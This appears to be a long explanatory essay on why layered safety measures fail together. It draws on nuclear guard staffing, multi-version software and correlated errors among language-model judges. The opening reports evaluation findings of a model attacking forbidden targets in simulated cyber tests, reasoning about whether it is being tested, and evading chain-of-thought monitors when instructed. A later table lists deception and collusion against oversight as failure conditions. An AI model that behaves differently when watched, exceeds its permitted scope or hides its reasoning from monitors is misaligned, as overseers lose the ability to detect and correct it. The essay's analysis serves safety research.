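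Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets in simulated cyber tests, and that it often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the results exaggerate the danger to real systems. The institute did not yet know whether this was so, and noted that other models had acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly calling real environments simulated.

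Separately, monitorability, or how easily a monitor can detect misconduct, declined from Sol to Astra. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from these instructed tests. It also says that monitors could detect many highly destructive actions from the actions alone.

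The two findings are connected because the monitor that counted severe misconduct relied on the chain of thought. If the monitor detected 90% of Sol's severe misconduct, its 73 flags would represent about 81 actions. If Astra also committed 81, its 34 flags would mean that detection had fallen to 42%. A fall that large seems unlikely for actions as visible as deleting data, but even a smaller fall would mean that Astra improved less than the flag counts indicate.

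No safety measure is known to have caused the decline. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It reports that this control increased during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and was correlated with the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. The company is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes were not the cause. Training could still have put indirect pressure on the chain of thought, for instance if rewards for good final answers also shaped the reasoning that led to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought a core goal of the company's research.

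Outside critics did not identify a safety measure as the cause either. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. Several worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. In Astra, one protection improved while another deteriorated, but there is no evidence that the first change caused the second.

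### More guards and less security

People can also respond to safety measures in ways that weaken other protections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to station more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, through common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

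Common-mode failure is failure from a common cause, as when an engine fire brings down an aircraft whose other engines still work. Each extra engine provides a spare but also adds another possible source of fire. In a guard force, the equivalent is a recruit who secretly works for the attackers. If each guard has an independent 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of at least one is 9.6% among ten guards and 18.2% among twenty. An insider can leave the site less secure than before by making possible attacks it would not otherwise have faced. This is not anti-complementarity, because the loyal guards may be as watchful as ever.

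Shirking is a form of anti-complementarity. Guards who expect their colleagues to notice an intruder may pay less attention, so each guard's miss rate rises as the force grows. NASA's Genesis probe crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. The crash does not prove this, because careful reviewers would also have missed the fault if they had all relied on the same misleading drawing, which would be correlated failure rather than shirking.

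Overcompensation happens when a new safety measure makes people feel safer and they take more risks. A manager who trusts a larger guard force may open additional dangerous facilities, and Norman says that drivers with seat belts drive faster, though he gives no figures. This is anti-complementarity because restraint, such as driving slowly or keeping the number of facilities small, is also a safety measure, and the new measure weakens it.

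Norman adds that conscientious workers will bypass a precaution that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are long and change often. Propping the door open only cancels the benefit of the lock, but writing down the password is closer to anti-complementarity, because a rule meant to make passwords hard to guess has led workers to keep copies that others can find.

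### How large the response has to be

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the effects Sagan described do not show that adding guards reduces security overall, because they could reduce the benefit of each new guard and still leave a substantial gain. Bunn accepted that the effects were real and added others. Managers may expand coverage by making tired guards work longer, hire in a hurry with weaker background checks, or hold down pay. He cited interviews with guards and other evidence that all of this had been happening at some US nuclear plants.

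But he also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a force with a real chance of winning would be more likely to fight. A larger force can also post two people wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. A single traitor would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers but should make little difference among twenty.

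How large a response must be to reverse the benefit of a new measure depends on how good that measure is. Measure A misses a share a of dangerous cases when used alone. Once measure B is added, A misses a share a′ and B misses a share b′. If their misses are independent, a share a′b′ gets past both, so adding B increases harm only if a′ > a / b′. The table applies this condition to a measure A that misses 10% of cases alone.

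| B's miss rate | Joint miss rate if A is unaffected | A's miss rate at which adding B has no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% | 12.5% |

If measure B is as good as measure A, adding B can make A completely useless and the pair will still be no worse than A was alone. But if B misses 80% of cases, even a small decline in A's performance can make the pair worse than A alone. So weak measures that make people feel safe are the most likely to backfire.

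The same calculation applies to safety training followed by a monitor. For o3, the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% leaves about 3 of every 100. If all of that improvement carried over to ordinary use, fewer covert actions would get through than before the training, even if a monitor that used to miss 10% of them stopped working altogether. If the training prevented only half of the covert actions in ordinary use, a rise in the monitor's miss rate from 10% to 20% would cancel the benefit. How much the monitor can weaken before the benefit is lost therefore depends heavily on how much of the measured improvement came from the model's awareness of the test.

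Whether people overcompensate for a safety measure depends on how many more risks they take in response. Suppose ten facilities each have a 2% chance a year of a successful attack, for an expected total of 0.2 successful attacks a year. More guards cut the chance at each facility to 1%. If managers respond by opening five more facilities, the expected total still falls, to 0.15. They would have to open more than ten for it to rise above 0.2.

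For shirking, Bunn compared several assumptions about how a guard's effectiveness changes with the size of the force. In Sagan's illustration, one guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard instead. He also tried a version in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and everyone improves by a fifth with each arrival until there are ten. If n guards each have an independent chance e of stopping the attack, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

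| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve up to ten guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, adding a second guard improves security. Each guard's effectiveness falls from 75% to 60%, but the pair would do worse than one guard only if each fell below 50%. Adding a third guard makes security slightly worse. Sagan's illustration puts each of the three at 45%, and they would match the pair at 45.7%, so whether the third guard helps or harms depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in an invented number.

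Bunn considers multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness drops to zero at six guards. This is weak evidence, since Sagan warned that managers misjudge the value of more guards. Bunn also says that effectiveness never collapses when the multiplier is 0.85. That is fair for the 15 guards he plots, where effectiveness is still about 70%, but the same formula gives only 18% for 30 guards. These objections don't undermine his main point, which is that nobody had published data on the strength of the effects, so nobody could tell from theory alone whether a real site was near the point where more guards would do harm.

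### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument and found support for two of its three hypotheses, common-mode failure and shirking, but not for the third, overcompensation. Only common-mode failure, which is not a form of anti-complementarity, reduced security on its own. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode failure.

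These results depend heavily on the assumptions, which the conference version of the study sets out in full. The simulated site needs ten fully effective guards and starts with eight. Managers keep hiring, within a budget, while they think security is too low. In the common-mode version, the site can supervise only ten guards properly. When the force exceeds that capacity by 20%, each guard's assumed chance of being an infiltrator is 20 times as high as with ten guards. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, so security falls and managers hire still more guards. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, security stayed close to the target even with all three of Sagan's mechanisms active, so the danger in this model comes from hiring faster than the site can supervise.

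In the shirking version, guards are fully effective until the force reaches ten. Their effectiveness then drops to 70% at twelve guards, 60% at fifteen and 55% at twenty, and never goes lower. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other assumptions give the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness levels off above zero. Under that condition, shirking alone is almost certain not to make the policy fail, because enough extra guards can always make up for a limited loss of effectiveness.

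By the same numbers, shirking can also do harm over a certain range. Ten guards have a strength of 10, but twelve guards at 70% have a strength of only 8.4, and fifteen at 60% have a strength of 9. It takes eighteen guards to do better than the original ten. The simulated managers get past this range because they keep hiring, but a real site that could afford only two extra guards would become less secure. The finding that shirking does not backfire therefore holds only for an employer who can keep adding people.

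In the overcompensation version, managers open new facilities when security looks good and use their facilities less when it looks poor. Guards and risks therefore grow together, and security stays near the target. But in the long run, the growing site needs more guards than it can supervise, and common-mode failure follows. Weaker attackers only delay this outcome, because managers who face a small threat expand until it becomes serious.

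A simulation cannot show how strong any of these responses is at a real site. Bunn proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already hold, by comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform. He recognised that the guards know when a mock attack is taking place, a difficulty that also affects tests of AI models. Guards who might relax on an ordinary night are likely to be alert during the exercise, so it would tend to underestimate shirking.

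## Why measures fail together

Two safety measures can miss the same cases even when neither affects the other. A common cause, such as the failure of a shared component, may affect both, or some cases may be hard for any measure to catch.

Shared difficulty needs no common part. Two inspectors who have never met may both overlook a crack that is almost too fine to see.

A common cause and shared difficulty can produce the same counts. In the earlier example, layers A and B each missed 100 of 1,000 dangerous cases, and both missed the same 60. A common cause could explain this if both layers read the same log of an AI agent's actions and gaps in the log made both miss 58 cases. Each layer would also miss 42 of the other 942 for unrelated reasons, and about 2 of those would coincide by chance. Shared difficulty could explain the counts equally well if the layers had no part in common but 167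 of the cases were well disguised. If each layer independently missed 60% of the disguised cases and none of the others, each would miss about 100 cases, and both would miss about 60 of the same ones.

The remedy depends on the cause. If gaps in the log are the problem, giving B a separate log would cut the joint misses to about 10, provided the two logs failed independently. Separating the layers would not help against disguise, so at least one of them has to get better at detecting it.

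Measures that share a component do not always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on separate machines. Both copies contained the same faults, yet the system survived 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of the faults took effect only in particular internal states, which the two machines did not reach at the same time.

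### Independent development and dependent failure

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so engineers have had separate teams write different versions. Early advocates assumed that if the teams worked independently, their programs would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow, even if the teams have no contact.

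Their model starts from the demands on a program, meaning the inputs it has to handle. Each demand x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a version picked at random from all the versions that programmers might write would fail on it. Two teams working independently amount to two random picks. The joint miss rate then follows in four steps:

1. On a given demand x, one version fails with probability θ(x).
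2. Because the picks are independent, both versions fail on that demand with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaged over the demands that occur in use, a single version fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²], where E means the average.
4. The variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives the result:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

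The squared average is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every demand that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently in that case and no other. Otherwise, one version's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes it more likely that the other failed too.

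Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with five demands and four possible versions, V1 to V4, which a team would write with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%.

| Demand | Share of use | Versions that fail | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | V1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | V2, V3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | V1, V2, V3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | V4 | 0.3 |

A single version fails with probability 0.0058, the average difficulty. A system that needs only one of two versions to work fails with probability 0.0037. If the versions failed independently, that probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336. The second version therefore removes about a third of the failures, instead of more than 99% of them. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same demand rises from 0.58% to 64%.

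The gap is so large because the program is so reliable. Every version handles the same 99% of demands correctly, so all the failures fall within the remaining 1%, which most versions handle poorly. Safety measures may well be in the same position, where most cases are easy and a few difficult ones cause most of the harm.

The formula gives an average over the pairs that two teams might produce, and particular pairs can be far from it. V1 and V4 never fail on the same demand, so that pair would never fail. V2 and V3 fail on exactly the same demands, so that pair would fail 0.85% of the time, more often than the average single version. The model can therefore help in deciding whether to build two versions, but Littlewood and colleagues stress that it cannot replace testing the pair the teams actually built.

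Eckhardt and Lee were mainly concerned with systems that decide by majority vote, where shared difficulty is more dangerous. When more than half of all possible versions would get a demand wrong, as with demands 3 and 4, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Under their formula for voting, a majority of three versions would be wrong 0.63% of the time, slightly more often than a single version. The cause is the same dependence that makes two layers less valuable than expected.

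### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same programming language and the same specification, which researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

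The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

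The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. This suggests that programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for almost anyone.

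They also suggest that testing may have made the remaining faults more alike, because it easily catches ordinary slips while misconceptions that many people share tend to survive. Suppose two filters each miss 100 cases, including 20 hard ones that both miss. If their developers fix 70 of each filter's other misses, each filter then misses 30 cases, including the same 20. The overlap has grown from a fifth of each filter's misses to two thirds, although the same 20 cases get past both. Correlation can therefore rise because the filters have improved.

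Multiple versions still brought a large benefit. The published counts allow a comparison of the average version with the average pair and the average group of three:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One version | 702 |
| Three versions, at least two of which fail | 37 |
| Two versions, both of which fail | 13 |
| Two versions, if failures were independent | 0.4 |

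Used as layers, two versions were about 50 times as reliable as one, but about 35 times less reliable than they would have been if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues also report that systems in which two of three versions had to be right were, on average, at least ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were still considerably less reliable than some single versions, which was inevitable because six versions had no recorded failures and no vote could improve on them.

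One objection is that the programmers were students and the program was short. Knight and Leveson reply that the most experienced programmer, who had worked at a leading space laboratory, also made several mistakes that others made. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers that also suggests dependence between versions. A second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, which is a useful gain but a modest one compared with what independent failures would give. Neither experiment shows how large the dependence would be for a different kind of program, let alone a different kind of safety measure.

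### When different methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that whatever is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. This is reasonable for two teams using the same methods, but less so for, say, a list of forbidden phrases and a human reviewer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore gave each method its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The joint miss rate becomes:

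P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and it equals the variance when the two difficulty functions are identical. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair does better than the independence baseline.

Suppose half of all dangerous requests are in plain language and half are in code. Filter A misses 2% of the plain requests and 18% of the coded ones, and filter B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type of request, 3.6 requests in 1,000 get past both, compared with 10 if their misses were independent across all requests. Two separately built filters that both had A's miss rates would let 16.4 in 1,000 through.

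It is easy to construct an example of negative covariance but hard to find one in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived and say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. It is more realistic to hope for a covariance close to zero, as in Yang's pairing of text-matching rules with a language-model judge.

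### Not knowing how hard the problem is

The same mathematics applies when the uncertainty is about the whole problem instead of individual cases. Nobody knows how hard alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) will be. Suppose an easy world and a hard world are equally likely. Each alignment technique fails with probability 5% in the easy world and 55% in the hard one, and within each world the techniques fail independently.

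Each technique's overall chance of failure is 30%, so the independence baseline for two techniques is 9%. But both fail with probability 0.25% in the easy world and 30.25% in the hard one, which averages 15.25%. The difference of 6.25 percentage points is the variance of the failure probability between the two worlds. The error from assuming independence grows as techniques accumulate:

| Number of techniques | All fail, assuming independence | All fail, allowing for the two worlds |
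|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.13% |

With ten techniques, the independence assumption understates the remaining risk by a factor of more than 200. Almost all of that risk comes from the hard world, though additional techniques still help in both worlds.

Experiments may not reveal this kind of dependence. Littlewood and colleagues show that when cases fall into classes, the total covariance is the covariance between classes, which comes from some classes being harder than others, plus the average covariance within classes. If the two worlds are the classes, all the covariance in the example lies between them. Researchers can run experiments only in the world they live in, where the techniques do fail independently, so they could correctly report a correlation of zero. A planner who doesn't know which world this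 is would still be wrong to multiply 30% by 30%.

If one technique fails, the probability that the world is hard rises from 50% to 92%, and the next technique's chance of failure rises from 30% to 51%. An organisation with a second technique in reserve should therefore trust it less after the first has failed, even if the two have nothing in common.

The probabilities are invented, and considering only two worlds is a simplification. Alignment could be hard in some ways and easy in others, so that one technique fails under conditions where another still works. The size of the covariance then depends on which techniques fail under which conditions.

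### Seven alignment techniques and seven conditions for failure

Dung and Mai tried to map shared failures across seven alignment techniques. Three are variations on current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model provides the ratings, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

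The other four depart further from common practice. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result.

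Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that the technique involves.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin to pretend to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the oversight that one is meant to provide over another.
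- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Evaluation: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the technique may fail under the condition. An asterisk marks a verdict that conflicts with another part of Dung and Mai's published paper.

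| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes* |
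| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

In their text, Dung and Mai call capability development a failure condition for Scientist AI and write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. They also describe dangerous generalisation as a key problem for representation engineering, but omit it from their summary of that technique's weaknesses. These differences matter most for iterated amplification, which has two weaknesses in the table and four in the text.

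Dung and Mai divide the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and share almost all their failure conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are expensive but avoid most of those conditions. Debate and representation engineering have intermediate costs and complement each other, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that may clearly cause both to fail.

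The three techniques are similar for both of the reasons described at the start of this section. They all adjust a model already trained on a huge collection of text, so anything that goes wrong in that first stage is a common cause of failure. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears to depend on representations of "evil" characters that the model learned at that stage. The evaluation condition is closer to shared difficulty. If good work is as hard to recognise as to produce, any technique that relies on feedback will struggle, whoever provides the feedback.

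A shared "yes" means only that each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under the condition, so it doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Suppose early deception arises with probability 10%. If two techniques always fail when it does, they fail together at least 10% of the time. If each instead fails independently in a fifth of such cases, deception causes both to fail only 0.4% of the time. The table would have the same entries for both pairs. Two techniques with no shared "yes" could also fail together because of an unlisted condition.

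The cost column also differs in kind from the others, because a technique whose cost rules it out is never put in place and so cannot fail as a layer. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and they leave out monitoring and safety tests, which many developers would combine with these techniques. The table is most useful for choosing which shared failures to study experimentally, and it does not supply numbers for a risk calculation.

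### Shared errors across language models

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in language models. The results matter for safety because developers use one model to check another, and sometimes ask several models to judge the same output, hoping they will make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement in that collection was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also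 tended to agree more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who chose this pair for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

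These figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate the joint miss rate. If two filters can only block or allow a dangerous request, the only wrong answer is to allow it, so they always agree when both err. Their agreement rate would be 100% whether they erred together on 1% of dangerous requests or on 50%. Another limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Models may therefore choose the same one without sharing any flaw beyond a reasonable misunderstanding.

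Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form it is:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Layers A and B are both right on 860 cases and both wrong on 60, so their observed agreement is 92%. Independent layers would agree on 82%, so the score is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. A score of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The full version also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

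Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty did not account for the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training may play a part, but the study did not establish a cause.

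Researchers found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So using a judge from a different company does not remove this bias if the judge and the model it grades make similar mistakes.

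The loss from shared errors can be severe when models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes:

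n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same error rates. On two other collections, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

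All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Still, at least one judge was right on 94.9% of the items. If the judges were layers and a single correct alarm were enough, the nine together would miss far fewer cases than the best judge alone, which was wrong on 28.2% of the items, though they would also raise many more false alarms. "Two effective votes" therefore describes the panel's value when the judges vote, not its value as nine layers.

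Kohli then tested whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation. He grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept any overlap due to differences in difficulty between the groups and removed the rest. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. Difficulty for language models might explain more, because an item can confuse most models but few people. The judges also shared a bias. When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors came from seeing a contradiction where the annotators had seen none.

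The problem seems to persist in more recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models as judges on RewardBench, a test in which they choose the better of two answers. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among several Gemini models from Google. The leading models were more accurate than openly available ones but shared more of their remaining errors. Models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within either group, so a weaker judge could still add independent evidence. The experiment does not identify what causes the correlations.

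A pair of judges with more correlated errors can still let fewer cases through than another pair, if each judge misses few enough on its own. Two judges that each miss 30% of cases, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, miss the same 11.1% of cases, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, miss the same 4.8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second pair is safer, even though correlation raises its joint miss rate by more.

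Most of these studies used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so their correlations may not apply to safety checks. Yang's test of safeguards for AI agents offers one direct comparison, in which the miss rates of two paired language-model judges imply an error correlation of about 0.43. That is close to the figures from the general tests, but it comes from one pair of judges and only 29 shared misses.

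## When a second measure repeats the work of the first

A second filter or judge can add little even when its errors are independent of the first one's, because the first already stops many of the cases the second would stop.

Economists call two things substitutes when the benefit of having both is less than the sum of their separate benefits. If V(A) and V(B) are the harms that measures A and B prevent alone, and V(A, B) is the harm they prevent together, the test is:

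V(A, B) < V(A) + V(B)

Subtracting V(A) from both sides gives V(A, B) − V(A) < V(B), so B adds less when A is already in place than it does alone. The measures are additive if their combined benefit equals the sum of their separate benefits, and complements if it exceeds that sum.

*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) calculates the value of an extra military unit. Each unit costs C and has an independent chance p of completing a task worth V. One unit has an expected payoff of pV − C and two have (2 − p)pV − 2C, so the second adds (1 − p)pV before its cost. If p is 60%, V is $10 million and C is $2 million, the first unit adds $6 million before costs, the second $2.4 million and the third $0.96 million. A planner should buy only two, because the third unit, though as good as the others, would add less than it costs.

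The same holds for any two independent layers against one risk. If their miss rates are a and b, the share of cases that both would stop is (1 − a)(1 − b), which is above zero unless one layer stops nothing. Independent layers that each stop some cases are therefore substitutes, so finding that two layers are substitutes doesn't show that either is defective.

Blanken and Lepore also consider a second unit that succeeds whenever the first fails, which makes the task certain to succeed. The second unit then adds (1 − p)V. When p is 60%, this is $4 million, less than the $6 million the unit would be worth alone. Substitution disappears only when p is 50%, because each unit then succeeds exactly when the other fails. Below 50%, the task cannot be certain to succeed. If each unit succeeds 30% of the time, for example, the task succeeds at most 60% of the time.

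### Catching the same cases and missing the same cases

Duplicated effort and shared blind spots sound like separate problems. On a single collection of dangerous cases, catching the same ones more often than chance and missing the same ones more often than chance are one fact. Let X be 1 when A misses a case and 0 when A stops it, and let Y be the same for B. Then 1 − X and 1 − Y record the catches, and

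Cov(1 − X, 1 − Y) = Cov(X, Y)

because adding a constant does not change a covariance and the two minus signs cancel. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 60 shared misses, A and B both miss 50 more cases than the 10 that chance would produce. They both stop 860, which is also 50 more than the 810 that chance would produce.

An engineer who finds that two filters catch the same attacks more often than chance would predict has therefore also found correlated failure. The comparison with chance is essential because good measures always catch mostly the same cases. In the example with shared misses, both measures stop 91% of the cases that at least one of them stops. If their misses were independent, the figure would still be 82%.

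The covariance also shows how much of B's lost value comes from correlation. If combining the measures leaves their miss rates unchanged, B's marginal contribution falls short of its effect alone by

(1 − a)(1 − b) + covariance

In the example, B prevents 900 harms on its own, but only 40 that A doesn't already prevent. Its contribution would fall by 810 of those 860 even if the two measures failed independently. The other 50 are due to correlation, and B would prevent them if its misses were independent of A's.

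### Where the two concepts come apart

Blanken and Lepore's independent units are substitutes even though their failures are uncorrelated. Measures that guard against different risks can have correlated failures without being substitutes. Suppose a company has a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions and a monitor that stops attempts to steal its model. Each day there is one dangerous request and one attempted theft. Both measures run on the same servers and work perfectly except on the 2% of days when the servers are down.

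Over 1,000 days, each measure alone prevents 980 harms and the two together prevent 1,960, which is the sum, so they are not substitutes. But because they share servers, they fail on the same 20 days. If each had its own servers, which failed just as often but independently, both measures would fail on the same day an average of only 0.4 times in 1,000 days. The company would suffer 40 harms on average in either case, but with shared servers the harms would come in pairs, which is worse if its emergency team can handle only one at a time.

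Two measures can also overlap almost completely in ordinary conditions but differ in the rare conditions that matter most. Suppose 990 of 1,000 dangerous cases are ordinary and 10 are rare. Measures A and B stop the same 900 ordinary cases and miss the same 90, but B stops all the rare cases and A stops none. B would stop 910 cases on its own but only 10 more when added to A, so by a simple count, having A in place removes about 99% of B's value.

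If an ordinary case does $10,000 of harm and a rare one does $10 million, B prevents $109 million of harm when used alone and $100 million when added to A, so the overlap removes only 8% of its value. A buyer who tested both measures on a random 100 of these cases would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no rare cases and concluding that B added nothing.

### Spare capacity and overlap

Donald Rumsfeld, as US defence secretary, said that a person doing a redundant task contributed nothing to the country's defence, while the strategist Frederick Kagan called redundancy a virtue in war. Blanken and Lepore trace part of this dispute to the word "redundancy", which people use for four different arrangements. They distinguish the four by whether the units are identical and whether the commander can use every unit's result or only the best one.

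| | Only the best result counts | Every result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units | True redundancy: parallel communication links, any of which can carry the message | Expanded capacity: the increase in US armoured divisions from five to 16 in the Second World War |
| Different units | Mission overlap: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any of which could devastate the Soviet Union | Portfolio diversification: the fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns that defended German cities |

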